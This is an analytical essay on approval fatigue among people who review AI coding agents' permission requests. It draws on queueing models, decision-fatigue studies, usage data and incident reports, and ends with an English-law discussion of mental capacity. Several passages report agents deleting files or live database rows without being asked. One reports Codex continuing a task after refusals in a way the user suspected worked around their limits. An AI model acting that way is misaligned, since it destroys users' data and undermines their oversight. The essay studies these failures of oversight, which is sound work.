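The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of each other, that one reviewer takes them in order without pausing for anything else, and that review times vary, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It gives long-run averages, so delays in a single hour could be much shorter or longer. If every review took exactly one minute, the average delay at 57 requests an hour would fall from 20 minutes to 10.5. If requests came in bunches, as they might when an agent reaches the risky part of a job, the average delay would rise.

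The most important assumption is that requests keep arriving however many are already waiting. An approval request halts the agent, so a principal with a single agent that does one thing at a time will never have more than one request waiting. If she is slow to answer, the agent sits idle, but no queue builds up. The table applies better to someone who oversees dozens of agents, or agents that carry on with other work while they wait.

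A queue can't keep growing without limit in practice, and the easiest way to contain it is to shorten each review. To keep up with 80 requests an hour, the principal would have to average less than 45 seconds per review. To hold the delay at 3 minutes, she would have to average 36 seconds. If she does this by settling for less evidence, a manager who judges approvals by how quickly people clear them would see an improvement, even if she had stopped reading the requests.

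### Losing and recovering the thread

The review takes one minute only if she can start judging the request as soon as it appears, and she has usually been doing something else. Before she can say whether the agent may delete a folder of scans, she has to recall what she asked it to do, what it has done so far, and anything she knows about the scans that isn't in the message. If she oversees several agents, the last request may have been about a different job. After deciding, she has to go back to her own work and remember where she was.

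If this takes 20 seconds per request on top of the minute, she can review only 45 requests an hour instead of 60. When requests arrive at 40 an hour, the average delay rises from 3 minutes to 12. The closer she already is to her limit, the more a small addition to each review lengthens the delay. The 20 seconds are an assumption, and the actual time would depend on how complicated the suspended task was and how long ago she last thought about it.

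Her own work suffers as well. Even without the extra 20 seconds, 40 one-minute reviews leave her 20 minutes in the hour. Under the assumptions above, that time is split into about 13 stretches averaging 90 seconds each, and few people could write a report in stretches that short.

A principal can save time by not trying to recall the context of a request, but then she has to judge it by its wording alone. "Delete the folder 'old scans'?" sounds reasonable to someone who has forgotten that it holds her only tax records. In the drift-diffusion model, forgetting weakens the drift, so she needs longer to reach the same accuracy. She is least likely to take that time when other requests are waiting.

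### The hungry judges

People can stop rushing once the queue is empty. Decision fatigue, by contrast, is the idea that making decisions is itself tiring, so later decisions get worse until the person rests. If it is real, a principal might judge her eightieth request badly even when she has plenty of time.

The best-known evidence comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. Two food breaks split the judges' day into three sessions. Prisoners' chances of a favourable ruling fell from about 65 percent at the start of each session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65 percent after the break. The researchers tentatively suggested that the judges became mentally depleted and defaulted to refusal because it was easier.

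Danziger and colleagues' conclusion depends on cases arriving in an order unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) interviewed attorneys and a parole judge, among others, and argued in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* that the order wasn't random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session and were less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that parole approvals still declined over a session when they took legal representation into account, but they didn't report whether the decline was as large.

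Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, found a further problem. The timing of breaks may depend on how long the next case looks, and favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones. A judge who wants a break soon will avoid starting a case that looks long, so cases that end favourably tend to come first after the break. Glöckner simulated a perfectly rational judge who never tires but plans her breaks this way, and her share of favourable rulings fell across a session almost as steeply as the real judges' did. When he assumed that she couldn't tell in advance how long a case would take, a drop of roughly 15 percent still appeared, because Danziger and colleagues had left the last 5 percent of cases in each session out of their analysis.

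Anyone who looks for fatigue in a log of approvals can make the same mistake. If a principal puts the awkward requests aside until after lunch, her approval rate will rise towards noon even if she is deciding as carefully as before.

The size of the decline, almost two standard deviations, also counts against fatigue as the explanation. Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* argues that no psychological mechanism could produce so large an effect. This is a good reason to doubt that fatigue caused the whole decline, but fatigue could still have caused part of it. Either way, lawyers should be wary of relying on the study. According to Chatziathanasiou's *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, legal writers often use it to argue for automated decision aids, even though the finding's validity is doubtful.

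### Is willpower a fuel?

Danziger and colleagues' idea of depletion comes from the theory of ego depletion, which Baumeister and colleagues named in 1998. According to this theory, self-control draws on a limited resource, so people who have just used some of it do worse at the next task that needs it. Hagger and colleagues pooled the published experiments and found a medium-sized effect of 0.62 standard deviations. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) acknowledge in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* that the effect shrank almost to nothing when another team corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

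Hagger and Chatzisarantis organised a replication in 23 laboratories with more than 2,100 participants, using a procedure fixed in advance. They measured an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* also reports failing to find the effect in data from the Many Labs 3 project.

Defenders of the theory object that the replication didn't tire anyone. Its participants had to follow complicated rules for crossing out the letter *e* in a text. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, points out that people in the original version first got used to crossing out every *e* and then had to resist the habit, whereas the replication skipped the habit-forming step. After a later multi-site test, Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego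 Depletion*, still considered the question open. The objection is fair, but if depletion appears only after a particular kind of effort, there is little reason to expect it from pressing "Allow" many times.

### Clinicians at the end of a shift

Studies of people at work avoid the problem of artificial tasks. In *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026) examined two million visits by Israeli soldiers to 317 doctors. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4 percent of visits at 8 a.m., compared with 8.0 percent at 4 p.m. Emergency referrals rose from 2.3 to 3.0 percent by noon, dipped after lunch and rose again. Earlier studies had found that doctors prescribed more antibiotics for colds and similar infections as they tired, but these prescriptions showed no consistent trend here.

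Gutman and colleagues attribute the changes to decision fatigue, but they knew only the time of each visit. A soldier who wakes up with a fever probably goes to the clinic early, so the doctors may have given less sick leave in the afternoon because their patients were less sick. Decision fatigue is also rather too flexible an explanation, because one could as easily attribute an increase in sick leave to tired doctors giving patients what they wanted.

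In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied nurses on a Swedish medical helpline, who rate how urgently each caller needs care on a five-level scale. Before seeing the data, they predicted in a registered plan that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent, to be safe, and would fall back more often on the rating they usually give for that kind of complaint.

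In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of the morning shift work alongside nurses who have just arrived, and the system gives both groups calls from the same pool in practically random order. On average, the nurses finishing their shift had worked 6.5 hours and handled 25.6 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and 4.2 calls for the new arrivals. The tired nurses' ratings were only about 0.07 of a level higher, with a plausible range from zero to about 0.15, and they were at most slightly more likely to give their usual rating. Comparisons of calls just before and just after a break showed, if anything, the opposite pattern.

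Andersson and colleagues calculate that the data favour "no effect" over their predictions by at least 22 to 1 in every test. That ratio overstates the evidence, because their statistical model allowed in advance for enormous effects, and such a comparison tends to favour "no effect" even when a small effect is real. The narrow ranges are better evidence, and they are consistent with a slight effect of fatigue on the ratings but not a large one.

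In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 percent of calls around eight in the morning and 19.3 percent around six in the evening. People who ring in the evening, when local clinics have closed, probably have different problems, but without the comparison between shifts, one could easily have mistaken this rise for decision fatigue.

Andersson and colleagues couldn't check whether a rating was right, so tired nurses might have made more mistakes in both directions without changing the average. The nurses also took only about 21 calls in a typical shift, with several minutes between them, so the study can't show how well they would have coped at the rate of a principal who gets eighty requests in an hour. The evidence for harm from haste is stronger than the evidence for harm from accumulated decisions, because experimenters can produce the effects of haste within seconds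 by changing an instruction or a time limit.

### Hours or decisions?

A principal may find the eightieth request hard because she has already handled seventy-nine others or because she has been at her desk since eight. Most of the evidence can't separate the effect of the number of requests from that of the hours worked. Gutman and colleagues recorded only the hour, and the Swedish nurses who had worked longest had also taken the most calls. Since those nurses showed hardly any change, neither hours nor calls can have mattered much at that pace, unless their effects cancelled out. For the parole boards, a meal break ended both a run of decisions and a period without food.

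*An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts. The more forecasts an analyst had already issued that day, the less accurate the later ones were and the more the analyst relied on rough shortcuts. Because the study counted decisions, it is closer to the principal's situation than a study of long shifts. But an analyst with a dozen forecasts to issue in one day has less time for each, and she may start with the companies she knows best. Either would make her later forecasts worse even if she weren't tired.

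## How people answer AI agents' approval requests

Researchers have only recently begun to study approval requests from AI agents, and most of their evidence concerns coding agents, which write and test software on a programmer's computer. A coding agent can usually read, change or delete any file that its user can. Much of the data comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code and so has a commercial interest in the conclusions.

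### When an agent stops to ask

A coding agent works in a loop. Its language model chooses an action, the software around the model carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next one. Fixed rules in that software usually determine whether the agent must stop and ask. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared the default rules of six agents. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent act without asking.)

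| Agent | Changing a file in the project folder | Using a file outside that folder | Built-in rules for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | About 150 |
| Codex | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses changes | 120 |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | 75 |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | None |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses | 122 |

Shell commands are typed instructions that can run programs and move or delete files. The software compares each command with its list of rules, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Some agents also run commands in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. If a command fails there, the software asks the user whether to run it again outside the sandbox.

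These defaults change quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code would use automatic review by default for its individual and team subscribers. Under automatic review, another model decides instead of the user whether an action may proceed. Most of what researchers know about people's answers comes from the older default, under which the agent could read and search files freely but Claude Code asked the user before the agent changed a file or ran a command.

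An approval request usually shows the command that the agent wants to run. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a request that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made after a user asked it to replace the word "hello" in a file. The request showed a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word, and searched the file for the result. One option was to allow the script and let the agent use the same editing command in future without asking. The user had to work out from the code alone that one word in one file would change.

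One task can produce dozens of requests because the model chooses each action only after seeing the result of the last, so it can't request approval for them all at once. An agent freeing disk space might list the largest folders, look inside each, compress one and delete another, with a separate command for each step. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source programmers worked with coding agents. The agents took about 2 million actions, or roughly 110 per session, and more than 45 percent of these were shell commands, an average of about 50 per session. Many of those commands only looked at files and would not have needed approval, and a few very long sessions probably raise the average. Still, Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from its prompts.

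### Approving commands and rejecting plans

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The share of refusals therefore fell by more than half, from 7 to 3 percent, but users may not have grown more careless. Claude Code was gaining users quickly (their number doubled between January and mid-February), so the two figures probably describe different people. The agent may also have made fewer bad requests as its models improved. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure.

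Anthropic sees such a high approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, since Anthropic doesn't report how many requests should have been refused.

Claude Code can also write a plan for a task and present it for approval, and users reject 39 percent of these plans. If users were too exhausted to judge anything on the screen, or trusted the agent completely, they should approve plans about as readily as commands. They approve commands more readily, so neither explanation is likely to account for their behaviour in general, though the approval rate for commands alone couldn't rule out either.

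The contrast between plans and commands doesn't show that users would refuse 39 percent of commands if they read them. Plans may deserve rejection more often, since a user can turn one down for being long-winded or starting in the wrong place. A plan is also easier to judge than a line of code, and it arrives when the user has just been thinking about the task. Rejecting a plan usually gets the user a better one, while refusing a command holds up the work. Anthropic doesn't report whether the same people answered both kinds of request, and people who ask for a plan may be more careful than most.

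### One dangerous command

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which requests are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request never ran the dangerous command.

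The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, a catch rate of 13.6 percent. Automatic review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, and let through only six of the commands that testers refused. In an earlier test, however, it had missed 17 percent of a small set of real unwanted actions.

Testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 95 percent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue may explain the increase, but even if it caused all of it, fatigue would account for only about an eighth of the dangerous commands approved late in a session.

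Tiredness is a poor explanation for the early failures, but habituation is still possible. In Vance and colleagues' experiment, response times to the score boxes levelled off after about four boxes. Anthropic doesn't define "early", so testers in that group may already have seen several requests. They may also have arrived with the habit, since professional testers have already dismissed many dialog boxes.

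The testers also had little reason to spend time reading requests carefully, because none of the files were their own and the command couldn't damage any project they cared about. By contrast, the students in the Android experiment, who refused most risky apps at first, knew exactly what to refuse and had course credit at stake.

The testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should, if anything, have made them more careful. People might still catch a larger share of dangerous commands on their own projects, but that share would have to more than triple to reach even half.

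There is more reason to doubt the decline within sessions. Anthropic doesn't say that it placed the dangerous command at a random position. Testers who approve everything quickly get through more prompts, so they may have been more likely to meet the command after the fiftieth prompt. The group that met it late would then include more people who were hasty from the start, and its lower catch rate wouldn't show that anyone had become hastier.

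The late figure of 5 percent may also be based on very few refusals. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers met the command late, but if the catch rate before the fiftieth prompt never exceeded 17 percent, the overall rate of 13.6 percent implies that at most about 300 did. Five percent of 300 is only 15 refusals. The late commands were probably no harder to recognise, though, because automatic review blocked about the same share of dangerous commands regardless of session length.

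Anthropic published these results when it announced that automatic review would become the default, a decision the results support. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands or report how many harmless requests the testers refused. It also doesn't report whether anyone asked the testers afterwards what they had approved. Their answers could have separated those who never read the command from those who read it and saw no reason to object.

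Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The agent had taken a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automatic review. The comparison is rough because users chose their own mode and tasks, and a model graded the harm. Some actions may also have run without a new prompt, under permissions users had granted earlier. Still, the figures suggest that manual approval lets some serious mistakes through on people's own projects too.

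People caught many more unwanted actions in an experiment with fewer requests, in which unwanted actions were more common. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the experiment, whose participants had no software background. Those who reviewed every action had only 18 to review, seven of which were overreaching, and they approved 40.3 percent of the overreaching ones.

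### What programmers say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others. The table gives some of the answers from the 107 respondents who reached the questions about permissions. They could choose more than one answer.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
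| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |
| Look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

Many respondents seem to glance at the type of action requested and slow down if it looks risky. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, and it would have saved the principal's tax records.

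People may not slow down for risky commands as reliably as they think. Someone who did should have caught most of the clearly dangerous ones in Anthropic's study, but 86 percent of the testers didn't. The testers differed from the survey respondents and had little at stake, so the comparison isn't conclusive. The survey answers are another reason for doubt, because 70.1 percent of respondents said, in answer to a separate question, that they paid close attention to permissions, many more than said they read requests carefully.

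Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people have become careless than the 33.6 percent who admit it. They recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online forums, so people with strong views about permissions may also be overrepresented. The survey is better evidence of how programmers see their own habits than of how often they miss something.

The interviews suggest why people stop reading. One participant said there were too many requests to go through, and had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after a run of similar requests. Others blamed deadlines. One recalled having three hours to deliver a piece of work and deciding to read nothing, test the result and ship it. Another said that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

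These explanations correspond to overload, habituation or learned trust, time pressure, and a judgement that reading takes too much effort. All of them could apply to one programmer at once, and 18 interviews can't show which matters most. Experience doesn't always make people less careful. One participant had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

Refusing a request may also accomplish less than the user hopes. After one participant refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and carried on with the task. The participant felt that Codex had worked around the refusals and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting their limits. The agent may not be wrong to look for another route, since a refusal can mean "don't do it this way" or "don't do it at all". But a user who suspects the agent will find another way has less reason to spend time deciding whether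 to refuse.

### Reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues looked for the effects of poor review in 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. In 158 of the reports, an agent had caused confirmed harm. The rest described demonstrated attacks, or weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone. In some of the worst cases, agents erased whole drives and irreplaceable personal documents. Of the incident and attack reports that indicated whether the user could recover, 40 percent involved permanent loss of at least some data or another irreversible effect, such as a leaked password.

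The researchers sorted the causes into three groups, and a report could belong to more than one. The model was a contributing cause in 168 reports, for example because it misunderstood its instructions. The software around it was a contributing cause in 218, often because a rule blocked one way of deleting files but not another. User review was a contributing cause in 105 reports, or 36 percent.

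In 80 of the 105 reports, the problem was automatic approval, typically because the user had chosen a mode that let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, a request appeared but didn't make clear what the command would do. The reports therefore contain more evidence about people who had stopped receiving requests than about people who answered them badly.

Zhong and colleagues say people turn off approval requests because answering hundreds in a session is a burden. This is plausible, but a public report can rarely establish why its writer chose a setting months earlier. The reports also can't show how common the damage is, because nobody knows how many sessions went well or how many losses people didn't report. Someone who clicked "Allow" without looking may be more willing to complain publicly about the agent than to admit they didn't look.

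### Turning the requests off

Many people don't answer requests one by one. Anthropic reports that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Sixty-two percent of users had used that mode at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

Others had written standing rules, deciding in advance about a whole class of actions. Among active users of Claude Code's command-line version, 49.5 percent had written a rule allowing some kind of shell command, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules were very broad. Anthropic counts 5 percent who allowed any shell command and another 43 percent with rules such as one allowing anything written in the programming language Python. These narrower-sounding rules give almost as much freedom, because a Python program can delete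 a folder too.

Because of these choices, the 97 percent approval rate covers only the requests that people still receive. The people most annoyed by requests may have stopped getting them, leaving more patient reviewers. Standing rules can also remove many harmless requests, so that a larger share of the rest are dangerous. Both changes should make refusals more common, yet users refuse only 3 percent of requests. But many of the remaining reviewers may be newcomers who haven't found the settings and don't know what to refuse.

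Turning requests off can be reasonable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2 percent of respondents were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. A programmer who turns off requests for an agent working on a disposable copy of her project makes one considered decision instead of eighty hurried ones. Turning them off on a laptop that holds the only copy of her tax records is much riskier. Anthropic's figures on how many people avoid requests don't distinguish between these cases, so we can't tell from them how many people are wrong to do so.

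### From approving to watching

People who stop approving each step may still supervise the agent in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) makes the best-known case for this, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20 percent of the time, compared with more than 40 percent for users with about 750 sessions.

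Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping, whether it stops because it has finished, has a question or was interrupted by the user. Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. A newcomer who approves every step has little need to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong.

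If this is right, people can approve fewer actions one by one without an equal fall in oversight. An experienced programmer may learn more from watching where the work is going than from reading fifty commands out of context. But Anthropic reports automatic approval and interruptions as separate averages, so the figures don't show that the people who stopped approving each action are the ones who watch. Some experienced users may let everything run while others do most of the interrupting.

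A higher interruption rate also doesn't necessarily mean that users are paying closer attention. A user who gets approval requests can stop an unwanted action by refusing it, but once requests are off, she has to interrupt the agent. The interruption rate would therefore rise even if she objected to as many actions as before. Many interruptions had little to do with danger. In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent, and because they had already got enough help in 7 percent.

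The most experienced users in the data are also unusually heavy users. They had opened their accounts after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so someone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who tried the agent and disliked it never became experienced users. Some of the difference between new and experienced users may therefore reflect who keeps using the agent, rather than a change in how people supervise it.

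The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes interruption rates as generally low and reports that even experienced users intervene in fewer than 10 percent of steps. These users therefore don't steer the agent constantly, but the low rates don't show neglect, since most steps may need no correction.

In independent data on programmers using Claude Code, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns, slightly less than Anthropic's figure for newcomers. Much more often, after about 46 percent of prompts, they waited for the agent to finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. Users pushed back about as often in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the code as in other sessions.

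This is good evidence that many users look at what the agent produces, but weaker evidence of a shift from approving to watching, because Baumann and colleagues compared sessions by how much code the agent wrote, not by the user's experience. They also found that the interruption rate stayed stable over time, although new users joining the data could have hidden a rise among existing users. All the programmers had agreed to publish their session records, and programmers who do so may be more engaged with their agents than most.

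Users objected to almost half of an agent's answers, mostly because of results they could see, such as a program that didn't work or a change they didn't want. They still committed code with security flaws, which are harder to notice. An automated scan found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines of committed code when the agent wrote virtually all of it, compared with 0.12 when people wrote it themselves. The sessions may have involved different kinds of work, so the agent isn't necessarily responsible for the whole difference.

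People may watch an agent less closely over time, just as they pay less attention to approvals. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2 percent of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary, but 40.2 percent said they let it run with little active monitoring. Respondents could give both answers, and some presumably watch only the work that worries them. Almost a third said they pay less attention once the agent has performed reliably several times, and 42.1 percent said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of its displayed reasoning because of tiredness, lack of time or too much information.

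Unlike watching an agent work, an approval request makes the action wait for an answer. Anthropic's autonomy study estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions it sampled from its customers' agents were irreversible, so a person who notices a mistake late can usually still repair it. But a command can permanently delete a folder of tax records in less than a second, before even an attentive person can interrupt.

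## Whether an overloaded approver has lost capacity

A programmer who approves an agent's commands without reading them may be overloaded, habituated, trusting or in a hurry. Whether she has also lost her capacity to decide depends on whether she could have judged the commands if she had tried.

### The argument in steps

Someone who believes that the principal lacked capacity for her eightieth request can argue as follows:

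1. Capacity belongs to a particular decision at a particular time, so her good judgement at nine o'clock doesn't settle whether she had capacity an hour of requests later.
2. She has capacity for the decision only if she can understand the request, appreciate what it means for her, reason about it and express a choice.
3. A large, fast stream of requests can stop her from understanding, appreciating or reasoning about one of them.
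4. She can therefore lack capacity for that request while the stream lasts, even if she regains it as soon as the stream ends.

The first two premises are standard in medicine and law. The third is ambiguous, because "stop" can mean that the stream of requests makes her unable to judge or only that it leads her not to bother. The conclusion follows only if she is unable to judge.

The causes differ in this respect. None of them impairs her ability to express a choice, since clicking remains easy.

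| Cause | What it disrupts | What would restore her judgement | Is she unable to judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Understanding and reasoning, because she lacks time to read every request and recall its context | A shorter queue | She can't judge all the requests, but may be able to judge any one of them |
| Haste | Reasoning, because she answers on less evidence | More time, or a reason to slow down | Only if she can't take longer |
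| Habituation | Understanding, because she misses the one detail that has changed | A box that looks different | Hard to say, because she may not know that she has stopped looking |
| Learned expectation of safety | Appreciation, because she knows that agents can destroy files but doesn't think of her own | A sign that this request is unusual | Usually not |
| Severe exhaustion | Understanding, appreciation and reasoning | Rest | Yes, if it is bad enough |

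Overload seems to be the strongest case for a loss of capacity, but a principal who can't decide a whole batch of requests properly may still be able to decide the one that matters. Suppose a full review takes one minute and eighty requests arrive in an hour. The principal can't fully review them all, but she can review any one of them, including the deletion, by spending less time on others. A two-second glance at each would take 2 minutes and 40 seconds and leave time for 57 full reviews. She therefore has the capacity to decide the request that matters, provided that a glance is enough to pick it out. If every request is a similar-looking line of code, a glance won't help, and she will review the dangerous one only by luck.

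### Unable, or not trying?

Capacity depends on what a person can do in her actual situation. A pianist on a plane, for example, knows how to play the piano but can't play one there. The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the main statute on the subject in England and Wales, explain that capacity concerns a particular decision at a particular time, "not any theoretical ability". The principal's intelligence and her knowledge of her own taxes therefore don't settle whether she has capacity.

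A natural test is to ask what would have happened if she had tried to judge the request and nothing else had changed. If the box would have stayed on the screen until she answered, and reading it would only have left the agent idle, she would probably have understood it, so she had the ability but didn't use it. If her employer had allowed her three seconds to judge a page of code, she would have failed however hard she tried, although nothing was wrong with her mind. If she had been awake for thirty hours and had read the same sentence three times without taking it in, she would have lost the ability itself.

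Now suppose that the software prints "permanently delete" in red, or makes her wait five seconds, and she immediately opens the folder and refuses. Five seconds can't cure exhaustion, so her refusal is good evidence that exhaustion wasn't the obstacle, but it doesn't rule out every other obstacle. A driver dazzled by headlights sees again as soon as the other car has passed, and her quick recovery doesn't show that she could see a moment earlier. Whether the principal had the ability all along depends on whether the new prompt removed an obstacle or only gave her a reason to try. Red letters on a message she could already read look more like a reason to try.

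Habituation is the hardest case. Vance and colleagues consider it an unconscious process, so the principal may not have known that she had stopped taking in the folder names. She could have read the name if she had decided to look, but nothing alerted her to the need. Saying that she was unable to decide to look stretches "unable" too far, because by the same reasoning anyone who forgets an appointment was unable to keep it.

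Researchers could separate the two possibilities better with an experiment than with a pause. They could keep the requests coming at the same rate and offer a generous reward for catching the next dangerous one. If people then caught it, they had the capacity to judge it under that load even without the reward. If they tried hard and still missed it, the load had probably taken that capacity away. Anthropic's study of professional testers offers only indirect evidence. Most testers who met the dangerous command early in a session, before a long run of requests could have worn them down, approved it.

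### Fatigue and panic in the English courts

English judges have faced a similar problem with patients. *Re T (adult: refusal of medical treatment)* (1992), a Court of Appeal case, concerned a pregnant woman with severe pneumonia who was taking a narcotic painkiller. After spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness, Miss T told hospital staff that she didn't want a blood transfusion. She then signed a refusal form that nobody had read or explained to her. When she became critically ill, the courts allowed the doctors to give her blood. Lord Donaldson, who gave the leading judgment, said that temporary factors such as shock, severe fatigue, pain or drugs can reduce or remove a normally capable person's capacity.

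This supports the idea of a situational loss of capacity, but the court didn't decide that tiredness alone can cause one. The trial judge had found Miss T capable despite her tiredness and pain. He authorised the transfusion because her refusal didn't extend to an emergency that might kill her. Lord Donaldson thought the evidence would have justified finding her unfit to decide, but he relied on the combined effect of factors including her accident, pregnancy, pneumonia, pain and medication. An hour of approval requests is a much milder strain than that combination.

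In *Re MB* (1997), the same court held that temporary factors such as fatigue remove capacity only if they are so strong that "the ability to decide is absent". Panic, indecision and irrationality don't in themselves amount to incompetence. Miss MB needed a caesarean because her baby was lying feet first. She wanted the operation and signed consent forms, but repeatedly refused the anaesthetic because she had a phobia of needles. Even by this standard, the judges found her temporarily incompetent, because a psychiatrist testified that, at the moment of panic, she couldn't consider anything except the needle or mask. The next morning, she signed another form and cooperated fully.

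A court can therefore find that someone lacked the ability to decide even though it returned within hours. Away from the needle, Miss MB understood why she needed the operation, and the psychiatrist expected her to agree if somebody calmed her down. Her case still differs from the principal's, because doctors had put the decision to Miss MB directly and repeatedly and she couldn't weigh it in her panic, whereas the principal clicked past a box without trying to weigh anything. The principal would resemble Miss MB more closely if she had stared at the message, known that it mattered, and been unable to think about it.

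### An impairment of the mind or brain

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity if she can't make a decision at the relevant time because her mind or brain is impaired or not working properly. The impairment may be temporary. She can't make the decision if she can't understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her choice.

An overloaded principal would have trouble meeting this definition even if she couldn't judge the request, because the definition also restricts what can cause the inability. A shortage of time is not an impairment of her mind. Habituation is part of how a healthy brain works, and expecting the next request to be harmless is a belief based on experience. Severe exhaustion is more likely to qualify. The official notes give examples including dementia, brain damage and a toxic confusional state, and don't present the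 list as complete. Coventry City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide for the public, explains that everyone has problems making decisions from time to time but that the Act is about more than that. A court might accept that someone who hadn't slept for two nights lacked capacity, but would be unlikely to accept that someone who was merely busy did.

The Act also presumes that people have capacity. Anyone who claims that a person lacks it must show this on the balance of probabilities, and an unwise choice isn't enough. A log showing that the principal approved each request within two seconds would be poor evidence, since it would look the same whether the principal was unable to read the requests or had decided not to.

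Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help her have failed. This includes explaining the matter in simple language or with visual aids. A software company that wanted to decide for the principal on the grounds that she was incapable would therefore have to try a clearer message first. The rule is less helpful for judging an approval she has already given, because it governs how others should treat her while they can still help. It doesn't establish whether she could have judged the request without help.

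### Capable adults in disabling circumstances

English courts can also protect some adults whose minds are unimpaired, using the High Court's inherent jurisdiction, a power that comes from judges' decisions rather than statute. In *Re SA* (2005), which concerned a vulnerable adult at risk of being taken abroad to marry, Mr Justice Munby held that the power covers people who can't give "a real and genuine consent" because of constraint, coercion, undue influence or some other circumstance. His examples of other circumstances include misinformation and fatigue.

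The Court of Appeal confirmed in 2012 that this power had survived the Act. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *DL v A Local Authority & Others* (2012), a summary by barristers, the case concerned a man accused of bullying his elderly parents. The courts assumed that both parents had capacity under the Act, but a local authority argued that their son's pressure had stopped them from deciding freely.

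The barristers illustrate the gap in the Act with a restaurant where the menu and staff use only Japanese. Diners who know no Japanese can't decide what to eat, although nothing is wrong with their minds. A judge with power to help should find them an interpreter rather than decide for them. The principal is in a similar position if she is asked to approve code that she can't read.

This is as close as English law comes to recognising a situational loss of capacity, but it wouldn't cover most overloaded approvers. Munby used "vulnerable adult" to mean, roughly, someone who may be unable to look after herself or protect herself from serious harm, or who has a substantial disability. He declined to set firm limits, but a healthy programmer with a long queue is far from his examples. The cases also mostly involved domineering relatives rather than heavy workloads.

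One case that Munby discusses bears on whether a quick recovery proves that someone was capable all along. G, a 29-year-old woman with a history of mental illness, lacked capacity while her father's powerful character overbore her will. She regained capacity after a court restricted his contact with her. The judge kept the restrictions because she would probably lose capacity again without them. He didn't infer from her recovery that she had been capable before. Likewise, if the principal's judgement returns in a calmer hour, the hectic hour may still have removed it, though G's illness made her loss of capacity much easier to believe.

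### Other explanations for the approval

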